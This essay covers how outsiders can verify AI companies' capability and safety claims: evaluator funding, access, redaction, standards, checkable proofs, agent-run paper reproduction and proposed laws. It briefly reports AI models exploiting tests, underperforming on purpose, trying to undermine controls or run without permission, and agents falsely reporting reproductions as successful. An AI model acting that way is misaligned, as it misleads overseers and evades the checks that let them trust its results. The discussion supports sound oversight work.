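Evaluators could sample claims at random only if they could test any claim without negotiating first. Several voluntary arrangements come close to allowing this for language models. How much readers can rely on an arrangement depends on who pays, who holds the test, what access the evaluator can count on and who can stop publication.

### Test owners that run every model

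If a test's owner runs every model itself, companies cannot prepare for the questions or choose which result to report. ARC Prize could therefore publish both results for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. But ARC Prize accepts credits from the companies it tests, and a company can still prevent a test by insisting on keeping the prompts, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

In July, NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, launched a similar program with public money. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in a sealed environment on data the models have not seen, using the same metrics and scoring for all of them. Because the program is publicly funded, it doesn't need credits from companies, but a company that expects a poor result can choose not to volunteer. RoboArena does something similar for robots by having many laboratories run the trials.

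Secret tests are also hard for outsiders to correct, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

### Who pays the evaluators

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models that anyone can buy, so they seldom need a company's permission to publish. Epoch AI runs its tests with Inspect, an open-source library from the UK government, and blocks bots from its log viewer to keep the questions out of training data. Epoch AI was least independent on FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the original problems. Artificial Analysis sells data and benchmarking services, so its customers can include the AI developers whose models it tests.

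Evaluators who want to see unreleased models or internal records have less freedom. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the company controls the terms, whether it invites the evaluator or pays for the work. The company may limit what invited evaluators can report, and paid evaluators have a conflict of interest.

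METR and Apollo Research have made opposite choices about payment. METR takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. It receives donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several companies give METR free model access even when it isn't evaluating them.

Apollo Research generally charges its clients a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot work on evaluations of that company.

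A company that pays Apollo can punish an unwelcome report by taking its business elsewhere. METR doesn't face that risk, but it still needs companies to invite it back. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. An evaluator's income would then depend less on any one company, but the companies as a group would still have influence unless someone else chose the evaluators.

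### What companies can keep out of a report

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. The report describes unusually generous access, including to each company's most capable internal model and its unedited reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had given them that right. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes.

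The companies could still remove any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a removal only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced such decisions.

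A company could also leave without METR announcing it, at any time before the company approved the use of its information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but not whether another left. If many evaluations worked this way, a count of the published ones would make companies' claims look more reliable than they are. Readers of METR's later assessment of Anthropic couldn't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

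In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

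Safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that they would not have employee-level access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but much harder to justify for an inflated test score.

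Apollo Research obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This is a small concession for OpenAI, and it helps readers judge how much to trust a favorable report.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the test | Access | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, partly with companies' credits | ARC Prize | API, if the company keeps no test data | A company can prevent the test by refusing the data terms |
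| Epoch AI on FrontierMath | OpenAI paid for the original problems | Epoch AI, though OpenAI owns the original problems | API | Nobody can block scores; OpenAI can block release of its questions |
| METR's four-company study | Donors, with free model use from companies | METR | Internal models and information | Companies could redact or withdraw, but not veto the report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo normally charges the company | No single fixed test | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | OpenAI wants time to fix findings first |

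### Standards for evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write common rules so that they don't have to negotiate every term alone. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's launch in San Diego, lists speakers from organisations including METR, RAND and SecureBio. The forum's standard, AEF-1, bars a company from controlling its evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest. METR used the standard for the four-company study.

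The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in a September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Evaluators would have no other significant business with the company and would get the same access as its senior risk staff. The company could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property. Evaluators would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the heads of Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

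Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. On employment, the form asks only whether an evaluator works for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. The journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator in METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" on the AEF-1 form. METR had disclosed the talks elsewhere, although the standard didn't require it.

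Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. None of this is evidence that an evaluator changed a result. Still, AEF-1 could cover past employment and job offers by adding two questions to its form.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on what an audit should contain. Former OpenAI staff founded it, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Its head, Miles Brundage, led a paper that sets out eight principles, including access to information and continuous monitoring, and four levels of assurance. The lowest level is an audit of one system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If evaluators adopted these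 levels, readers could tell how thorough each evaluation was.

Governments and companies have written guidance too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for outside evaluators. The document leaves out tests of agents, where differences between harnesses cause much of the trouble. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can confirm a company's results, make the methods more independent or add expertise. But it recommends them only "where appropriate", and in a voluntary system the company decides when that is.

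### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the most specific advice on harnesses, which is to choose one that suits the claim. To find out how much a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest harness a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use one harness, or a small set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, the evaluator should use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could make.

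The playbook asks evaluators to report the budget in tokens, time, attempts and money. In an AISI test of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. An evaluator who stops at that limit should present the score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Evaluators should also check whether the model cheated, refused to answer, had already seen the questions, was given a broken task or underperformed on purpose. For example, METR estimated from the raw results of its GPT-5.4 test that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR disallowed successes that came from exploiting the test.

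OpenAI gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models and, when they need it, access to the models' reasoning. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding harness. Using Codex probably raises OpenAI's scores, but many customers also use it.

The playbook has no rules on payment or on a company's power to stop publication, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to following the advice for its own launch scores. It advises evaluators to label comparisons between systems with different set-ups. Three months later, OpenAI published such a comparison on ARC-AGI-3 and labelled it only in a footnote.

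### Letting a third party produce the launch scores

A more ambitious proposal is for companies to stop producing their own headline scores. A company would give an outside organisation API access to its model at least a week before launch and say which tests it wanted. The organisation would run them by a standard method and commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the company wanted its own harness used, the organisation would run the tests with both harnesses and report two scores. Euro NCAP, a similar scheme that carmakers join voluntarily, has published crash-test ratings since 1997.

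Cost is the weakest objection to outside testing, because the company already pays to run the tests. If an outside run replaced the company's own, the extra expense would mostly be staff time.

Speed is a more serious problem. METR's tests, for example, take at least one or two weeks per model. Companies also change models and settings in the last days before a launch, so the outside organisation might test a version that customers never get. It could run short tests with automatic grading in a week, but would have to publish the results of long agent tests later.

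Both sides risk leaks, because the company has to show outsiders an unreleased model and the test owner has to send secret questions to the company's servers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a few staff can see. Apollo Research also limits sensitive information to as few people as practical. These measures protect the company, but not the test owner's questions.

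Companies also have little reason to give up control of the test results that serve as their best advertising. Large customers could change that by refusing to sign contracts without scores from outside testers.

### Conferences and journals

Academic publishing has had its own rules for years. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, trace them to a checklist on code and data that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2019 and other major conferences later adopted. The Association for Computing Machinery awards separate badges for publicly available material, material that reviewers have examined and results that somebody has validated. Authors can show secret material to reviewers without releasing it.

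Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require more of papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough. Authors would normally release everything needed to re-run the evaluation. If release would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the material instead. If that were also impossible, the authors could mention the claim only as background, not to justify releasing the model.

The proposal leaves out ordinary capability scores unless authors use them to argue for a decision about safety or release. It also can't cover the many, often poorly documented claims that companies publish only on their websites. In a 2025 transparency index that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

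The Chinese company DeepSeek submitted a paper on a major model, the reasoning model R1, to Nature. The journal published it in September 2025 after review by eight referees, and released their reports with the company's replies. In response to the referees, DeepSeek described its training in more detail and added information about safety. Anyone could already re-run the tests behind R1's scores, because the company had released the model's weights in January.

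The referees could not re-run the training. DeepSeek released only samples of its training data, and repeating the work would also have required the code and a great deal of computing power. The referees therefore had no complete dataset in which to check the company's reply that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. The paper also appeared eight months after the model, too late to help people decide whether to believe the launch announcement.

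### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can include code that lets a computer check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with such code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error.

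A Lean file contains the exact statement of a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Anyone can download the file and rerun the check, usually with few resources and with the same result each time. The reader doesn't need the model, the company's permission or any trust in whoever wrote the proof. If a wrong sign makes a step invalid, Lean rejects the step. But it can't find mistakes in an argument that nobody has translated into Lean, and nobody has translated the arguments in more than half of the manuscripts.

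People still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. If a file proves that every even number that is also odd has some property, Lean will accept it, because no such number exists and the statement is therefore true of all of them. A real mistake would be harder to spot, such as a definition that excludes the difficult cases. Readers also need to check that the file doesn't assume an extra axiom or leave a step unproved, which Lean can list for them.

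This doesn't work for robots because a success rate describes many physical events, including ones that haven't happened yet. A video can show that a robot packed one box, but not how often it will succeed. To check a claimed success rate of 96%, someone has to run more trials or trust the records of earlier ones. Software falls between the two because anyone can test a program, but tests cover only some of the ways it can fail, as the faults in SWE-bench Verified showed.

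A valid proof also doesn't show how capable the model is. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Lean can't confirm that percentage, how much computing the model used or how much help it got from people. Outsiders would need the model or complete logs to check these. Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems fills part of this gap by fixing the problems and the budget in advance.

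### AI agents that reproduce papers

For experiments without a formal proof, AI agents might make re-runs cheap enough to become routine. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RECLAIM* on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper they chose one result in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The result usually came from the cheapest experiment that still supported the main claim. The agent had to run the experiment itself and reach the chosen result within a set tolerance.

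Each agent received the paper, whatever the authors had released and a budget of up to 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. At the study's price of $2 an hour, that is at most $192. The agent had to install the software, fix errors and decide how to spend the time. Salunkhe and colleagues divided the papers by what their authors had released:

| What the authors released | Share of 687 papers examined | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of four agents |
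|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 4 of 33 (12%) | 15% |

The remaining papers had no experiments or depended on material the agents couldn't get. Each group had only about 33 papers, so the results are imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval for the 41% figure runs from about 26% to 58%.

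The agents usually stopped early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6.2% of the time available and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

The attempts cost $4,835 in total, or about $12 each and $66 per successful reproduction. A conference could afford to try every suitable paper at these prices, but someone also has to check the agents' reports. The agents reported 128 successes and the grader confirmed 73, so at least 55 of the reported successes were wrong or unsupported. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, fewer than the 27 the grader confirmed.

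The grader was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. It ignored the agents' conclusions and traced each number back to the run that had produced it. An agent that copied the answer from the paper got zero. Three people also graded the attempts without seeing the model's scores. Their judgments of which attempts had succeeded matched the model's with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect, so the grader was useful but not reliable enough to settle a dispute alone.

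A success is much more informative than a failure. If an agent runs a paper's original code and gets the published number, the result is at least repeatable. A different number could be due to the agent, the hardware, chance or the paper. In 76 attempts, the agent followed the method properly but still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues could not say why, because no person had tried the same papers on the same computers. In an earlier effort, people working without the original code reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%), but those were different papers.

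Stronger agents would probably do better. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and agents have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an easier test that includes only papers whose code already runs. The organisers of a larger project, the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, also treated the agents' verdicts as untrusted and re-checked every reported disproof of a paper.

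RECLAIM excludes papers that need a paid or closed API, and therefore most of the claims that AI companies make about their best models.

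## Laws that give outsiders data or access

A company can leave a voluntary arrangement or never join one, but a law could make its consent unnecessary. If companies had to report raw data, anyone could re-analyze it. If a government body tested the systems, outsiders could compare its results with the company's, though they usually couldn't repeat the test. A right of access would let evaluators re-run or re-test a system even if the company objected.

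The United States requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars. The laws in force for language models mostly concern catastrophic risks, and the strongest American provisions are still proposals.

### Crash reports without mileage

NHTSA's Standing General Order is the only source of national data on self-driving car crashes in the United States. NHTSA has amended it three times, and the latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 in damage, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). They now have five days to file a report instead of one (Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA announce autonomous vehicle framework*). They also don't have to report a crash that another company has already reported (FleetOwner's *NHTSA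 loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025)).

These changes save researchers a lot of sorting, but they make it harder to follow a company over time. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the incidents in their sample too minor for a reasonable person to report to police, so a steep fall in reports after June 2025 could come entirely from the new threshold. NHTSA also acknowledges on its data page that companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as full automation, or the reverse, in older records.

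The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. Reporting continued, since the federal data include crashes from as late as September.

The order still had no mileage requirement in July 2026. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. Monthly figures matter because these fleets grow so fast. Suppose a fleet drives 1 million miles in January, 2 million in February and so on, up to 12 million in December. It drives 78 million miles in the year, but only 21 million by the end of June. If it has 21 crashes in those six months, its true rate is 1 per million miles. A researcher who knows only the annual total and assigns half of it to each half-year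 will get

$$\frac{21}{39} = 0.54 \text{ per million miles}$$

which is 46% too low.

Mixing supervised and driverless driving also causes errors. Waymo had 89 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 of them under human supervision. Dividing all 89 by its 50 million driverless miles would give 1.78 crashes per million miles instead of 1.28.

Teoh and colleagues also propose changes to the crash records:

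- NHTSA would keep one record per crash, or at least mark the most complete one. All vehicles in a crash would share an incident number, even if one company owned several of them, as when two Cruise cars sideswiped each other.
- Each record would show whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact.
- Injuries would follow the scale that American police use, so that researchers could compare them directly with human crashes.
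- Companies could no longer black out an entire narrative, and NHTSA would give more guidance on partial redactions.

Companies can object that narratives reveal trade secrets, and in April a judge accepted that argument for Tesla's narratives. Standard codes would avoid much of this conflict, because a researcher who can see that a crash was a rear-end collision with a deformed bumper and no injuries has less need of the company's description. Competitors can use monthly mileage to see how fast a fleet is growing, but Waymo already publishes its mileage by city.

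With these changes, researchers could download the data and calculate a rate for every operator, as they already can with the federal database of fatal crashes. The companies would still supply the mileage, so NHTSA would need to check some of it against vehicle logs.

In Europe, regulators can see evidence that outsiders can't, as when the Dutch authority checked Tesla's FSD statistics. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report safety problems to the authorities rather than to a public database. American researchers may therefore have better data than European researchers, though not as good as European regulators have.

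### Testing by governments

The British government set up AISI in 2023 without any legal power to demand access to a model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, also began with voluntary agreements. Neither needs permission to test a model whose weights can be downloaded, and CAISI tested several of DeepSeek's in 2025. For a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview, AISI needed Anthropic's cooperation.

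AISI's report on Mythos Preview gave the public a second assessment of a model that few people could use. But Epoch AI had to read some of AISI's scores off charts, and outsiders could not re-grade the attempts. A government tester could help by publishing the outcome, budget and harness for each attempt, without revealing how to attack anything.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to provide access. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. A researcher would benefit directly only if the Commission appointed them or published the results.

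In the United States, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on 1 June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Congress is considering a firmer basis for testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

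| Proposal | Stage | Who would test | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve the model first |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July, revised in November | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |

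Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, some government approval already happens, but no law specifies what the tests must cover or what the public may learn from them.

An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy run the tests. Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part before releasing a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

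SAFE would do the most to help outsiders check claims about unreleased systems, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. But most of it would not take effect for 18 months, and tests written into a law could easily be out of date before evaluators started work. Epoch AI measured o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and 14 months later the best model scored 87% on the corrected problems.

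*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private testers instead of having Congress pay CAISI to do the work, because adequate tests don't exist yet and someone has to develop them quickly. Private organisations could try different methods, but a government tester doesn't depend on the developer for its income.

But governments have their own interests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an administration intent on winning the AI race, particularly against China. Such a goal could influence which models a government tests and how it presents the results, which is another reason to publish the underlying data.

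### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to giving outside evaluators a right of access to language models. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary and Meta declined to sign it, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". A company that has signed the code must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model before release. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator.

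After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards. Researchers could use that last version to measure what a model can do without interference from safety filters, which affected Claude Fable 5's score.

The company publishes criteria for applicants but decides itself which ones to accept. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers a stronger right to data from very large online platforms, because a national regulator decides who qualifies. A similar rule for AI models would stop a company from turning away its critics.

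The code is also limited to systemic risks. It could help someone check a claim about hacking ability, but it wouldn't require a developer to give access to a researcher who only wanted to reproduce a model's score on a general science test.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also bars them from making false or misleading statements about those risks. But it doesn't require them to let outside evaluators in, so a company can comply by stating that none took part.

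Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. They call it a first step and say California needs a stronger evaluation system. The law has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

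At the federal level, companies have made promises instead. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, xAI, signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball calls the accord self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It had no deadlines at first, but in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

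### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, details how a legal right of access might work. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in committee. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, as Targeted News Service reported, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The terms below are from the July text, and some may have changed.

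The bill would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their protections against catastrophic risk were adequate. To get a licence, an organisation would have to set out the benchmarks and methods it planned to use, so its work could include re-running a developer's tests.

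The verifier would be entitled to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information it reasonably needed. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. METR instead sent companies a draft of its four-company study a week before publication. The verifier would also have to describe any important limit on its access, whereas METR disclosed a removal only when it considered the missing material highly relevant.

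These provisions don't give university researchers the right to test a model. The company would choose which licensed organisation to hire, and everyone else would depend on what was published. Developers would have to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments in a machine-readable format when they released a model, but the July text doesn't list individual answers or grades among the required contents.

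The bill would prohibit developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in these release reports or conveying "a false impression". The second part matters because misleading claims are often literally true. A ban on false statements alone would not cover Anthropic's public wording about its research speed-up, for example. The broader ban might cover it, but only if the wording appeared in a release report. The bill also makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

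The bill probably would not cover OpenAI's table of ARC-AGI-3 scores, because a score on puzzle games is not an assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Secrecy, small firms and captured evaluators

Companies worry that an outsider with full access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. The July bill would let them restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on company premises. Companies could also redact trade secrets and security details from published reports, but would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the government the full text. Under METR's agreement with Anthropic, readers learned that important evidence was missing but had no assurance that a public official had seen it. The bill would give readers that assurance, although they still couldn't check the evidence themselves.

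These rules could still be abused. Restrictions on note-taking may be reasonable for an unreleased training method, but they would make it very hard to re-analyze thousands of test results. A company could reduce the risk by providing a secure computer on which the auditor can run calculations and keep the code.

To spare small firms, the bill's duties depend on size:

| Category | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside check |
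|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
| Very large developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and licensed verifier |

A developer must meet both thresholds in its row. One of the bill's sponsors said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office. An earlier federal draft went further and excluded firms with revenue of $50 million or less from its definition of a frontier developer, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. The state laws apply some duties to developers of any size.

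The bill also covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, as Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out. This leaves out most robot policies. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of data. A model with 3 billion weights, roughly the size of π0, would reach the threshold only after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 3 \times 10^{9}} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{15} \text{ tokens}$$

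or 5.6 million billion, which is far beyond any collection of robot recordings. A claim that a robot packs boxes with 96% success would therefore remain as hard to check as it is now.

Evaluators may also become too close to the companies that pay them. The bill would bar an annual auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and would bar payment that depends on the result. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, which would give them a reason to be strict even with a valuable client.

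But a verifier could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored. This rule is fair to careful verifiers, but it also encourages a nervous verifier to list every weakness it can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Rules on payment don't prevent an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company. People with the right skills often move between evaluators and AI companies. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report about California's law has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. Their moves don't show that the report is biased. A law that required complete separation from the industry might leave few qualified evaluators. It would be more practical to require a waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed, and to have the regulator assign verifiers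 instead of letting companies choose.

### Protection for researchers who have no invitation

Most re-runs of language-model tests needed only an ordinary account, and no special law protects that work. Sending test questions to a public API is normally lawful, but a company can close the account if it thinks the researcher has broken its terms. The risk of closure is greatest when a test involves getting around safety filters, because the researcher may look like an attacker.

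The main US law against hacking prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy covers the search for security flaws, which is different from measuring how often a model answers correctly. It also doesn't prevent a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In 2024, US copyright officials declined to exempt researchers who bypass technical protections to study generative AI for problems such as bias.

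The EU code gives evaluators more protection. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases.

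A national law could extend the same protection to anyone who tests a publicly available product under similar conditions. The burden on companies would be small, since they would not have to provide special access or reveal secrets. Researchers would still have to pay for the API, but they could publish an unwelcome score without risking the loss of the account they need to rerun the test.
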